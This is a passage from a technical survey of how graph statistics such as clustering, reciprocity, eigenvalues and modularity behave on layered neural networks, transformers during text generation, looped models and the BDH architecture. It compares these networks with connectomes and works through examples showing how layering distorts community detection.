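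Researchers can avoid the forced zero in clustering by defining the graph differently. In *Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (2020), a node stands for a group of units in every layer, and an edge means that two groups exchange signals. The paper generates graphs with different clustering coefficients and path lengths, builds a network from each, and compares their performance at a similar computational cost. The design still determines the clustering, but here the choice is deliberate. *Functional Network* (2022) bases its graphs on the activity of units in fully connected networks and reports small-world coefficients from 1.6 to 5.0, whereas the wiring of a network with no skip edges would give 0.

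### Random walks and eigenvalues

Some statistics depend on signals circulating. Lin and colleagues simulated a walker that moves through the fly's giant strongly connected component, following a random outgoing connection from each neuron it reaches. In the long run it spent 61.2% of its time on just 3% of the neurons, many of them in a region that exchanges signals with the rest of the body. The same walker in the four-layer network would reach the last layer after at most three steps and stop there, so its long-run behaviour would show only which layer comes last.

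PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, scores nodes by how often a random walker visits them. Lambiotte and Rosvall (2011), in *Ranking and clustering of nodes in networks with smart teleportation*, point out that the long-run visit frequencies are guaranteed to exist and be unique only if the graph is strongly connected (and the walker doesn't return at fixed intervals). The usual fix is to let the walker jump to a random node with some probability at each step, typically 15%, and whenever it reaches a node with no outgoing links. Lambiotte and Rosvall call these jumps a "necessary evil" because the results then depend on the rule for jumping.

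In the four-layer network, the scores depend almost entirely on how the walker jumps. If it can land on any neuron, it spends 12%, 21%, 30% and 37% of its time in layers 1 to 4. If it always restarts in layer 1, where inputs enter the network, the shares are 31%, 27%, 23% and 19%, which reverses the ranking of the layers. For ranking, Lambiotte and Rosvall prefer to choose the landing point in proportion to incoming weight. This makes scores less sensitive to how often the walker jumps, but here it gives the first layer a score of exactly 0 because no connections lead into it.

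*Ranking in evolving complex networks* (2017) describes another workaround, which is to delete nodes with no outgoing edges. This does little harm to most graphs, but in a layered network it removes the output layer, which leaves the layer before it without outgoing edges. Repeating the procedure deletes the whole network.

Methods that find communities from flow have the same difficulty. They look for groups of nodes in which a walker stays for a long time, but in a layered network the walker leaves its layer at every step and can't return without a jump. Lambiotte and Rosvall reduce the influence of jumps by not counting them as movements between groups. On artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes with known communities, this recovered the right groups at any jump rate until about 70% of each node's links led outside its own group. Those graphs weren't layered, though, and jumps change the walk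 much less when the walker can circulate without them. Some brain graphs also need jumps, and *Modular decomposition of Markov chain* (2019) uses them for two mouse networks, but in a four-layer network the walker has to jump after at most three steps.

The same problem appears in the adjacency matrix A. The entries of Aᵏ count the paths of k edges between each pair of neurons. In the example, each neuron in layer 1 has nine paths of three edges to each neuron in layer 4. No path has four edges, so A⁴ = 0. A matrix with a power equal to zero is called nilpotent, and all its eigenvalues are zero. An eigenvalue λ satisfies Av = λv for some nonzero vector v, so A⁴v = λ⁴v. Since A⁴ = 0, λ must be zero.

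This argument doesn't depend on the sizes of the weights, so a trained network and an untrained one have exactly the same eigenvalues, and we can't distinguish them with any statistic based on the eigenvalues of A alone. *Spectral Properties of Matrices Associated with Some Directed Graphs* (2008) accordingly calls the spectral theory of acyclic graphs "not particularly interesting". Replacing A with a normalised Laplacian, a related matrix common in clustering, doesn't help much, because *Normalized graph Laplacians for directed graphs* (2011) proves that an acyclic graph's Laplacian has no eigenvalues other than 0 and 1.

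Software may nevertheless return nonzero eigenvalues. According to *Google matrix analysis of directed networks* (2014), rounding errors can strongly affect matrices of this kind. In the worst case, an error of size ε in a network of L layers produces false eigenvalues of size ε^(1/L). With a typical error of 10⁻¹⁶, that is 0.0001 for four layers but about 0.7 for a hundred, and someone could easily mistake the larger value for a sign of recurrence. Dropping the directions of the edges gives a matrix with real nonzero eigenvalues that depend on the weights, though the bipartite structure still forces them into pairs of opposite sign.

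### What training can change

Training can affect some graph statistics if the analysis includes the weights or prunes the weakest edges, as most researchers do. It can't change reciprocity, strongly connected components, clustering or small-worldness in a strictly layered network, because an edge that doesn't exist has no weight, and pruning only removes edges. The zero eigenvalues also remain. Training can change clustering only where the design allows triangles. For example, *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) reports that weighted clustering rises with stronger regularisation, which penalises certain weights during training. Since the clustering isn't zero, the network can't be strictly layered.

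Degree is the clearest example of a statistic that becomes informative only after pruning. In an unpruned network, a neuron's in-degree is the width of the previous layer and its out-degree is the width of the next, so in the example every neuron in a middle layer has a degree of 6 and every other neuron has a degree of 3. Removing the weak edges allows neurons in the same layer to have different degrees. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) applies a cut-off to the connections among 8,192 neurons of a trained language model with an unconventional design. A few neurons have far more of the 46,820 remaining connections than the rest. Researchers have to choose the cut-off, as they do for synapses in a connectome.

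The weighted degree, which studies of neural networks usually call node strength, depends on the weights, but the layout still affects it. *Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks* (2022) shows that with random initial weights, the variance of node strength grows in proportion to the number of edges. Before any training, the variance is therefore twice as large in the middle layers of the example as in the outer ones. The useful comparison is between the same network before and after training. *Deep learning systems as complex networks* (2018) makes this comparison for a deep belief network, an older kind of layered network that learns without labels. Node strengths initially followed a bell curve around zero. After training on images of handwritten digits, they were mostly negative, with a long positive tail that reached 30 or 40.

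In *Deep Neural Networks via Complex Network Theory*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) trained 30 copies of each of several types of network and compared node strength and its variation within layers. These measures distinguished networks by architecture, activation function (the nonlinear function each unit applies) and number of layers. All three are design choices, so the differences are weaker evidence about learning than a change during training would be.

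An unpruned network fixes each neuron's total number of edges but not how many are positive or negative. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to tell apart an easy pair of digits (0 and 7) or a hard one (7 and 9). They then shuffled the weights in seven ways without retraining. Accuracy stayed high only when the shuffle preserved the distributions of positive and negative degree and the original sign of each edge. When they kept the signs but made all weights equal in size, the network for the easy task still worked well, while the one for the hard task fell to chance. This is better evidence than a correlation because it tests which features of the graph the network needs to work.

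Modularity can change with training as well. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), the weights between layers became more modular when the noise in each unit grew faster with its activity. But Speidel, Takaguchi and Masuda warn in *Community detection in directed acyclic graphs* (2015) that a layered network can score high on modularity just for being acyclic if the null model allows loops.

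Small patterns of connections, or motifs, are harder to judge. Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network with layers of 31, 20, 10 and 4 units on two artificial data sets, starting from three kinds of random weights. They sorted the edges into classes such as strongly positive and close to zero, then looked for patterns that were more common than in randomised graphs. One of the two most significant four-unit patterns was the diamond, in which one unit has edges to two others and both of those have edges to a fourth. The unpruned network contains 62,500 diamonds before training, because any unit forms one with any two units in the next layer and any one in the layer after that. The diamond was already prominent in the initial weights. Zambra and colleagues acknowledge that the layered topology itself may produce some of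 their motifs. Shuffling edges only between the same two layers would be a fairer baseline.

Studying only layered networks also makes it hard to tell whether graph structure affects performance. Stier (2024), in *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained more than 80,000 of them with different depths, widths and training settings. Accuracy tended to fall as layers were added, but Stier calls such networks "structurally not very interesting" and turned to networks built from random DAGs, in which degrees and path lengths can vary. For 10,000 of these, a statistical model using all the graph properties, which were fixed before training, explained 97% of the variation in accuracy on handwritten digits. It explained almost as much using only the numbers of nodes, edges, sources and sinks. The number of sinks, meaning nodes without outgoing edges, was by far the most important property,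 which Stier attributes to its direct relation to the number of weights. Without these four counts, the model still explained 93%, so the remaining properties do predict accuracy, although some of them may also be proxies for size.

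## Is a transformer still acyclic when it generates text?

A transformer has no loops when it runs once from input to output. But to generate text, it runs once for every token, and each run's input includes the token produced by the previous run. Whether this makes the model recurrent depends partly on whether the graph gives each run its own set of nodes or uses the same nodes for every run.

### Unrolling a recurrent network

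A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial network with loops. It processes a sequence one token at a time and keeps a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) writes one layer of such a network in roughly this form:

yₜ, hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ represents the current token, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state from the previous step, and yₜ is what the layer passes to the next layer. A graph with one node per unit has cycles because the hidden state returns to the layer that produced it. Unrolling the network gives each unit a separate node at each step. The unrolled graph is a DAG because a hidden state can affect later states but not earlier ones.

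Suppose two neurons, a and b, excite each other with a delay of one step. With one node per neuron, the edges are a→b and b→a, and reciprocity is 1. Unrolled over three steps, the graph has six nodes and the edges a₁→b₂, b₁→a₂, a₂→b₃ and b₂→a₃, and reciprocity is 0. Unrolling the fly's brain would also lower its reciprocity to 0, because signals take time to cross a synapse. A connectome has loops because it uses one node for each neuron, however often the neuron fires. A fair comparison requires folding the transformer's graph in the same way, by merging all the copies of a component into one node.

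### Folding the transformer

GPT-2 small uses the same heads and MLP neurons on every token, so the full graph for a ten-token prompt contains ten copies of each, one for each token position. Within one pass, a component can affect only components that come later in the model, at the same position or a later one.

Merging the copies removes the positions but keeps the order of the layers. Every edge still runs from an earlier component to a later one, so the folded graph is a DAG too. Folding an RNN, by contrast, creates a loop, because its hidden state passes from a layer to the same layer at the next step.

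*Transformers are RNNs* (2020) argues that any transformer layer that attends only to current and earlier positions is an RNN. Its hidden state is a running memory that each token adds to, and the recurrence is over time, not depth. Under this description, one could draw each layer's memory as a node with an edge to itself. But the memory accumulates only what arrives from earlier layers and never receives the layer's own output, so every strongly connected component is still a single node.

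### The loop through the sampled token

In the folded graph, generation adds the missing edge, which runs from the output back to the embedding. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) defines generation as a process in which the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling step picks one, and the process repeats on the sequence with that token appended.

This one edge, from the output back to the embedding, makes the whole graph a single strongly connected component. Every head and neuron lies on a path from the embedding to the output, because each reads from the stream that the embedding starts and writes to the stream that the output reads. One can therefore get from any head or neuron to any other by following a path to the output, crossing the new edge to the embedding and following a path forward from there.

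The table shows how the edge changes the graph of GPT-2 small. In this graph, one component connects to another if the second can in principle read what the first writes. The graph has 37,010 nodes, including one for the embedding and one for the output, and about 628 million edges.

| Statistic | GPT-2 small, one pass | GPT-2 small, generating | Fly brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest strongly connected component | 1 node | 100% of nodes | 93.3% of neurons |
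| Reciprocity between components (neurons in the fly) | 0 | 0 | 0.138 |
| Average path where one exists (in the fly, within the largest component) | 1 | 2.1 | 4.42 |
| Edges to cut to remove every loop | 0 | 1 | at least 180,000 |

GPT-2 is more recurrent than the fly by the size of its largest component or by path length, but less recurrent by reciprocity. The new edge joins only the output to the embedding, so it can't make any connection between two heads or neurons reciprocal.

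The last row explains the disagreement. Cutting one edge removes every loop from GPT-2. The fly has about 180,000 reciprocal pairs, each of which is a loop on its own, so removing every loop would require cutting at least one connection in each pair. The number of edges to cut therefore distinguishes a single bottleneck from dense local feedback, which the size of a strongly connected component can't do. Csikos's score includes this number.

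The bottleneck is also narrow. GPT-2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so a token carries at most log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits, whereas the vector used to choose it has 768 entries. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *T²MLR*, argue that this limits how far intermediate steps of reasoning can persist from one token to the next.

### What the key-value cache carries forward

Besides the sampled token, software normally keeps a key-value cache from one run to the next. The cache holds the key and value vectors that each head computed at each position, so that later positions can use them without recomputing them. GPT-2 small adds 18,432 numbers to the cache for every token, far more information than the 15.6 bits that a sampled token can carry at most. Pathway's *Why search for a brain-inspired network?* (2026) calls the cache's growth "append-only" because new entries don't change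 the old ones.

The key-value cache never carries information to an earlier layer. Only the attention heads in layer 5 read the entries for layer 5, and their output goes to later components. If layer 10 computes something at one token, layer 11 can use it at the next token, but layer 2 can't unless the result influenced the choice of token. The cache is also redundant in principle, because deleting it and running the model on the whole text again would give the same keys and values, apart from rounding errors. The cache therefore adds no edges to the folded graph beyond those attention already provides.

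Cai and colleagues tested how much this matters with a task in which every step depends on the last. The input is a series of permutations of five objects, and the model must give the arrangement after each one. An RNN can do this with a fixed number of layers, but a transformer needs more layers for longer series. The shallowest method transformers are known to learn takes log₂ N layers for N permutations, so four layers can handle 16. To make the task hard for RNNs as well, the researchers also had the model look up each arrangement in a random table at the start of the input. The table is hard to fit in an RNN's fixed-size hidden state.

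They then gave a four-layer transformer a recurrent path, which mixes a vector from a deep layer at one position into a shallow layer at the next. After training on series of up to 32 permutations, this transformer got nearly all series of those lengths completely right. The same transformer without the path failed to learn the task, and so did an LSTM (a classic type of RNN), although both trained for more than twice as many steps.

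The input contained only the table and the permutations, so the models couldn't read their earlier answers. Five objects have 120 arrangements, and a single token can identify any one of them. A transformer that wrote down each arrangement before working out the next could carry the state forward in its text. The loop through the token is therefore sufficient for this kind of problem when the state is small enough to write down.

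The bottleneck seems to reduce accuracy in ordinary reasoning, but only moderately. Cai and colleagues added their path to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it briefly on mathematics. The model with the path solved 39.9% of a set of school-level word problems and 18.0% of a harder set, compared with 35.8% and 12.8% for the same model trained identically without the path.

### Models that reuse their layers

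Other recent designs, called looped language models, put a loop inside the computation of a single token by passing the stream through the same layers several times. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) describes them as having an input block, a recurrent block and an output block. If these have 2, 4 and 2 layers and the recurrent block runs eight times, a token goes through 2 + 8 × 4 + 2 = 36 layers, although the model has only eight distinct ones. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) converts an ordinary pretrained model into this form. The converted model receives the same representation of the input at every pass, and the number of passes varies during training so that the shared layers learn to work at different depths.

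Whether such a model has loops again depends on how its graph is drawn. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) points out that it can be seen as a deeper transformer whose layers share weights. In this unrolled view, it is a DAG. In the folded view, each component in the recurrent block can read what every other component in the block wrote on the previous pass, so the block is one strongly connected component with a reciprocity of 1, whatever its weights. Reusing layers therefore changes the reciprocity in this view from 0 to 1, unless researchers first remove the weaker couplings. The architecture forces both values, so neither is evidence of learning.

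Among other variants, *Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026) repeats only a few layers at a time, and *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) carries a feedback vector from token to token alongside the cache, much as Cai and colleagues do. The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed for training. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites a report that training a recurrent model can take as much as training a feedforward model ten times its size.

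### The Dragon Hatchling

Pathway, an AI company, has built a language model, BDH, with a more brain-like graph. *The Dragon Hatchling* presents it as a network of neurons that interact only with their neighbours. The neurons exchange signals along connections fixed by training. A second set of connections changes as the model reads. When one neuron fires just after another, the connection between them grows stronger, a rule neuroscientists call Hebbian learning. These changes are the model's memory of the text. All the layers share one set of weights, so each layer is another round of activity on the same graph.

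The version that Pathway trained, BDH-GPU, departs from this picture to run efficiently on graphics chips. Its neurons communicate through a shared vector, typically with 256 entries, instead of through individual wires. Pathway's researchers recover a graph by multiplying the matrix that neurons use to write to this vector by the matrix they use to read from it, which gives a weight for every pair of neurons. BDH-GPU performs about as well as GPT-2-type transformers of the same size, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

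Pathway's researchers measured modularity in a model with 24 million parameters and 32,768 neurons. Among a quarter of the neurons, which have 67 million possible connections, they kept only the positive weights above a cut-off, which they varied. Modularity peaked at a cut-off of about 1.0 and stayed almost constant as they lowered the cut-off to include more than a million connections. In that range, the modularity of random graphs and of products of random low-rank matrices quickly fell to 0.

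An untrained BDH-GPU is also a product of random matrices, so the comparison with random matrices is strong evidence that the communities come from training and not from the narrow shared vector. The usual null model also suits this graph better than it suits a layered graph, since any neuron may connect to any other. But the published curve describes only one part of one model, which the researchers chose as representative of the five they trained. Because the degrees in this graph are so uneven, rewired graphs with the same degrees would be a stricter baseline than random matrices.

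It is also unclear what the communities do. Pathway's *What emerges in trained BDH models* (2026) describes them as "learned rather than explicitly designed" and suggests that they allow specialised parts to emerge. However, its main example of specialisation is a single connection that strengthens whenever the text mentions a currency, which does not show what a community does.

### Does the loop through the token count?

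There is a good case that generating text makes an ordinary transformer recurrent in the sense that matters. A single pass has a fixed number of layers, but a model that writes out its reasoning can use each result in the next step for as long as it keeps writing. Pathway, which is critical of transformers, accepts that this lets them, in theory, carry out any computation. The folded graph also follows the connectome convention of one node per component. If a brain's loops count even though they disappear when unrolled over time, it seems arbitrary to exclude the transformer's.

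The argument against counting this loop is that it runs outside the network. An animal's movements also change what it senses next, but no connectome has an edge from the muscles to the eyes. When the *Platynereis* larva swims, it changes the light that reaches its eyes. Connecting its muscles and swimming cells back to its senses would put far more of the larva into one strongly connected component, just as the token edge does for GPT-2. Counting the loop for GPT-2 but not for the larva would bias the comparison. Also, in pretraining a transformer normally predicts the next token of existing text, so its own outputs don't return as input, although they do when developers later train it on its own reasoning.

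The analogy with movement isn't perfect, because the world alters an animal's actions before they reach its senses, whereas the sampled token returns unchanged. The first view is more convincing for questions about what a transformer can compute, but the second is more convincing for graph statistics, because the edge from output to embedding is the same in every transformer that generates text. Even an untrained GPT-2 that produces gibberish has this edge, and all 37,010 of its nodes also belong to one strongly connected component.

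## How does layering distort community detection?

A layered network can look modular even before training, because the usual baseline, the configuration model, lets any node connect to any other. Training can then change that modularity. Layering can also hide real groups, because neurons that work together in the same layer have no edges between them.

### Communities made of consecutive layers

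Suppose a network has 12 layers of n neurons each, with an edge of weight 1 from every neuron to every neuron in the next layer. The neurons within a layer are interchangeable, so the network can't have learned anything. There are n² edges between each pair of neighbouring layers and 11n² in total. Most studies ignore the direction of the edges when they look for communities. In that case the degrees add up to n² in each of the first and last layers, 2n² in each of the ten layers between them, and 22n² overall.

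Now cut the network into three blocks of four layers. Only the edges from layer 4 to layer 5 and from layer 8 to layer 9 run between blocks, so 9/11 of the edges lie inside them. The degrees in the three blocks add up to 7n², 8n² and 7n², so the share of edges that the configuration model expects inside the blocks is (7² + 8² + 7²)/22² = 162/484. The modularity is therefore

Q = 9/11 − 162/484 ≈ 0.82 − 0.33 ≈ 0.48

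The width n cancels out. The resulting value is almost as high as the 0.499 that Therianos found in the brain of a fruit fly larva, although here the communities are just consecutive layers.

The score is high because the configuration model places most edges where the architecture allows none. In the real network, every edge runs from one layer to the next, but in the directed version of the model only 9% do. Another 8% join neurons in the same layer, 37% run backwards, and 45% skip forwards over at least one layer. Any group of neighbouring layers therefore contains far more edges than the model predicts. Using the directed version of Q doesn't help, since it is 0.49 for the same three blocks.

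No other division into whole layers has a higher Q than these three blocks. The highest possible Q also depends on depth. A network with four equal layers reaches only 0.17 when cut in half, whereas one with 100 layers reaches 0.81 when cut into ten blocks. A deep network may therefore have a higher Q than a shallow one only because it has more layers.

The blocks can also score higher than structure that a network has learned. Suppose training divides the 12-layer network into three parallel pathways, each with a third of the neurons in every layer, and weights within a pathway are three times as large as those between pathways. The pathways then contain 60% of the total weight, compared with an expected 33%, so their Q is 0.27. The blocks of layers still score 0.48, so an algorithm that maximises Q would choose them over the pathways. Even if the pathways had no connections to one another,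 maximising Q would split them, because cutting each one in half between layers 6 and 7 would raise the score from 0.67 to 0.74.

### Neurons with no edges between them

In the modularity formula, two neurons in the same community contribute Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m. If they are in the same layer, Aᵢⱼ is zero and the contribution is negative, so making each layer of the 12-layer network a community gives a Q of −0.09. Two neurons in the same layer can only end up together if the community also includes enough of the neurons they both connect to in neighbouring layers.

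Neurons in the same layer of a feedforward network may do closely related work without connecting to each other, so methods that look for densely connected groups can miss the relationship. One solution is to group neurons by the inputs and outputs they share, as Winding and colleagues did for the fly larva. Vasiliauskaite and Evans (2020), in *Making communities show respect for order*, developed a method of this kind for directed acyclic graphs (DAGs). Their example is three papers from 1964 that independently described the Higgs mechanism. The third cites the first two, but the first two don't cite each other, even though they are very similar.

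Their method, called siblinarity, only allows communities in which no node has a path to any other. It counts the successors that two nodes share and subtracts the number expected from a null model. (It can also use predecessors.) In matrix terms, it replaces A with AAᵀ, whose entry for nodes i and j is

(AAᵀ)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ AᵢₖAⱼₖ

It then applies a modularity-like formula to this new matrix and uses an adapted Louvain method to search for the best division. If the edges are unweighted, each entry is the number of successors two nodes share. For two neurons in an artificial network, the entry would be the dot product of their outgoing weights.

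Vasiliauskaite and Evans tested siblinarity on a random graph of 64 nodes in a square grid. One axis stood for time and the other for space, edges ran only forwards in time, and nearby nodes were more likely to connect. Ordinary modularity produced communities that were close together in space but spread over several time steps. Sorting nodes by the longest path leading to them had the opposite fault, producing layers that stretched across all of space. Siblinarity mostly grouped nodes that were close in both. In a food web from Florida Bay, it put the green turtle with much smaller animals such as shrimp and isopods, because they eat some of the same things.

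The method can also break a graph into very small pieces. In a citation network of 27,770 physics papers, it found 10,806 communities, of which 7,352 contained a single paper.

In a dense layered network such as the 12-layer example, a path connects any two neurons in different layers, so a siblinarity community can't extend beyond one layer. All the neurons in a layer also have the same successors, which makes each layer a single community (except the last, which has no successors to compare). Siblinarity therefore recovers the architecture here too, but as single layers instead of blocks. To find groups within a layer, researchers would have to use weight sizes and apply the null model to one layer at a time.

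Stochastic block models are a more flexible alternative. They assign each node to a block and assume that the expected number of edges from node p to node q is

ξₚ ξ_q C_ab

where a and b are the blocks of p and q, C_ab measures how strongly block a connects to block b, and the two ξ terms allow some nodes to have more edges than others. A block doesn't need any internal edges. Neurons that never connect to one another can share a block if they connect to the rest of the network in similar ways.

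Lee and Battiston (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Stochastic Block Model for Directed Acyclic Graphs*, adapted this model to directed graphs without cycles. Their version places the nodes in a sequence in which no edge runs backwards, and estimates that sequence together with the blocks and the number of blocks. They compared it with a block model that ignores order, using simulated graphs of 250 to 1,000 nodes. The model that ignores order gave positive probability to many edges that couldn't exist, and its estimates of the number of blocks were substantially wrong.

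Even this model doesn't fully describe a strictly layered network. A sequence rules out backward edges, but it still allows an edge from one neuron to a later one in the same layer, or to one several layers ahead. The blocks would have to account for the absence of these edges, and the simplest way is to reproduce the layers. The model also treats edges as counts, like citations, so it would need a different formula for neural network weights.

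### Null models that respect the layers

It is also possible to keep modularity and change what it expects. Speidel and colleagues designed a version of the configuration model for DAGs, which also keeps each node's place in the order and only allows edges that respect it. The general formula takes into account how many edges pass over each layer without stopping. In a strictly layered network no edge does, and the expected weight from neuron i to neuron j simplifies to

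Pᵢⱼ = kᵢᵒᵘᵗ kⱼⁱⁿ / W

if j is in the layer after i, and to zero otherwise. Here kᵢᵒᵘᵗ is the total weight leaving i, kⱼⁱⁿ is the total weight arriving at j, and W is the total weight between the two layers.

In the 12-layer network with equal weights, Pᵢⱼ is n × n/n² = 1 for every edge, which equals the edge's actual weight, so Q is zero for every division. The table compares the two null models on this network and on the version with three pathways.

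| Network | Division | Q, configuration model | Q, order-respecting model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All weights equal | Three blocks of layers | 0.48 | 0 |
| All weights equal | Three parallel groups | 0 | 0 |
| Weights three times as large within pathways | Three blocks of layers | 0.48 | 0 |
| Weights three times as large within pathways | Three pathways | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The order-respecting model removes the score for the blocks and leaves the score for the pathways unchanged. It still can't join parallel neurons directly, because they have no edges between them. But it no longer penalises grouping them, since Pᵢⱼ is zero for two neurons in the same layer.

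In practice, however, Speidel and colleagues found that ignoring order did little harm. They searched for communities in two networks of citations between physics papers, with about 30,000 and 27,000 papers, by maximising ordinary modularity, its directed version and their own order-respecting version. They then scored every result on all three measures. In both networks, the division that scored highest on their own measure came from a method that ignored order, but only by 0.729 to 0.726 in the larger network and 0.633 to 0.632 in the smaller. They concluded that using ordinary methods on DAGs "may be practically innocuous".

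The communities differed more than the scores. Of the pairs of papers grouped together in either the order-respecting division or an order-blind one, only 28% to 46% were grouped together in both. But the order-blind divisions also differed from one another, with overlaps of 29% to 64%, so much of the difference may arise because these networks have many divisions of nearly equal quality under any null model.

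There is good reason to doubt that the conclusion holds for a neural network. Each layer in the citation networks was a publication date, so there were thousands of layers, with an average of seven or eight papers each. A paper could cite work from any earlier date, but it cited only about a dozen of the thousands of papers available. Papers on the same topic presumably cite one another so often that the order of publication hardly matters. A fully connected network has no such topics. Its neurons have every edge the architecture permits, and before training the layers are the only structure. Switching to the order-respecting null model lowered the score of an ordinary division by 0.003 in one citation network and 0.024 in the other, but it lowers the score by 0.48 in the 12-layer network.

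There are hints of the same thing in the smallest networks that Speidel and colleagues studied, which recorded which ants attacked which in five colonies. Each network had 20 to 70 ants in four to eight layers. Among the approximate methods, the one that respected order got the best or joint best order-respecting score in four of the five colonies. In three colonies, the researchers could calculate the best division exactly under every null model. The ordinary and order-respecting divisions were identical in one of these. In another, 82% of the pairs of ants that were together in either division were together in both. In the third, the overlap was only 34%, although the two divisions had similar order-respecting scores of 0.352 and 0.361.

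In *Block-corrected Modularity for Community Detection*, Narimanzadeh, Hiraoka and Kivelä (2025) tested the null models on networks with equally wide layers. They generated graphs with 200 layers of 200 nodes, in which two groups ran through all the layers and nodes had twice as many edges within their group as outside it. Edges could skip layers, but longer ones were rarer. With the directed configuration model, the detected communities matched the two groups no better than chance, however common the long edges were. They instead divided the network into early and late layers, much like the blocks in the 12-layer example. This shows that the wrong null model can hide groups completely, although these graphs were still far sparser than a typical neural network.

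Community detection with the null model of Speidel and colleagues recovered the groups when long edges were rare, but its accuracy fell sharply as they became more common. The model implicitly assumes that the number of edges decreases exponentially with the number of layers they cross. Narimanzadeh and colleagues therefore proposed a null model that takes the number of edges between each pair of layers from the data, and using it recovered the groups however common long edges were. In a strictly layered network, its formula reduces to the one above, so the choice between them matters only if edges can skip layers.

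### Normalised cuts and shuffled weights

The best-known study of clusters in trained networks handled layering differently. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, ignored the direction of the edges and used the absolute values of the weights. They measured clustering with the normalised cut, or n-cut, which is

n-cut = Σ_c (weight leaving cluster c) / (total weighted degree of cluster c)

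A lower n-cut means better separated clusters. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connections, by weight, that lead outside that cluster. Filan and colleagues divided their networks into 12 clusters using a standard algorithm based on the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian. For comparison, slicing a uniform network into 12 equal parallel parts gives an n-cut of 11.

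The n-cut contains no null model, so it also favours blocks of layers. In the 12-layer network with equal weights, the three blocks have an n-cut of 1/7 + 2/8 + 1/7 ≈ 0.54, compared with 2 for three parallel groups. Filan and colleagues accounted for this afterwards by also clustering 50 copies of each trained network in which they had shuffled the weights between each pair of neighbouring layers. Shuffling keeps the layers, their widths and the collection of weights between them. A cut that runs between two layers therefore has the same n-cut before and after, so it can't make the trained network look better than its copies.

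Filan and colleagues also divided networks into two clusters. The networks had 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and 10 outputs. The n-cut was between 0.31 and 0.33 for both trained and shuffled networks, and none of the 40 trained networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. If all the weights were equal, cutting such a network between its first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of 0.34. This suggests that the algorithm simply separated the early layers from the late ones. The results with 4, 7 or 10 clusters were similar to those with 12, and Filan and colleagues concluded only that their findings don't extend to very small numbers of clusters.

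The table shows some of their results with 12 clusters, after they removed 90% of the weights during the last part of training. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and L1 and L2 penalize large weights.

| Task and training | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
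| Digits, with L2 penalty | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Digits, with L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Random images, too many to memorise | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| Random images, memorised | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |
| Digits, with random groups set before training | 5.75 | 9.20 | 5 of 5 |

The random images are the best evidence that the clusters are related to learning. Networks trained on 60,000 of these images with random labels couldn't learn them and were no more clustered than their shuffled copies. With only 3,000 images, the networks memorised them and became about as clustered as those trained on digits. Neither training nor removing weights is therefore enough to produce the clusters.

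In another experiment, Filan and colleagues placed two digits side by side in each image. Networks that had to add the two digits were more clustered, relative to their shuffled copies, than networks that saw two digits of the same kind and only had to name that digit. This fits the idea that clusters form when parts of a task can run in parallel. But networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of lines were no more clustered than those trained on the lines alone, so the idea doesn't explain all the results.

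A few nearly disconnected neurons can produce a very low n-cut even if the rest of the network has no clear groups. Networks trained with an L2 penalty on weights occasionally had an n-cut close to zero, apparently because small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues discarded these networks and trained new ones until the n-cut was well above zero. The discarded networks were the most clustered by their own measure, so removing them didn't exaggerate the findings. Nearly disconnected neurons may also explain the n-cut of 2.72 for shuffled networks with the L1 penalty, which leaves most weights close to zero.

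The last row of the table shows a limit of shuffling. Before training, Filan and colleagues randomly assigned each hidden neuron to one of ten groups, strengthened the weights within groups, and weakened those between them. After ordinary training, these networks were by far the most clustered relative to their shuffled copies and as accurate as the others. Comparing a network with its shuffled copies controls for the layers but not for the initial weights, so a comparison with the untrained network is still necessary.

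### One layer at a time

Analysing each weight matrix separately prevents blocks of layers from forming. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) treated each matrix as a bipartite graph, with input neurons on one side and output neurons on the other. They divided both sides into k clusters and measured the share of the squared weights that connect an input to an output in the same cluster. If the clusters were equal in size and the weights had no structure, this share would be 1/k.

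With two clusters, the share was about 0.6 in an image classifier and 0.60 in Pythia-70m, a small language model, compared with 0.5 by chance. In Pythia-70m, it was 0.24 with four clusters and 0.12 with eight, where chance is 0.25 and 0.125. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the clusters in ordinary networks are highly entangled.

Even the 0.6 may overstate the structure, because the chance level of 0.5 assumes clusters of equal size. If one cluster held 72% of the neurons on each side, uniform weights would also give 0.6. The scores near chance, however, may be too low. The algorithm clusters inputs and outputs separately, and its published description has no step for matching the two sets of clusters. If the wrong clusters were paired, even a clearly modular matrix could have a low score.

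Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to be modular. They arbitrarily chose clusters of equal size and added a term to the training objective that rewards weights inside them. This worked well, with Pythia-70m scoring 0.98 with two clusters and 0.95 with eight after two passes through the fine-tuning data.

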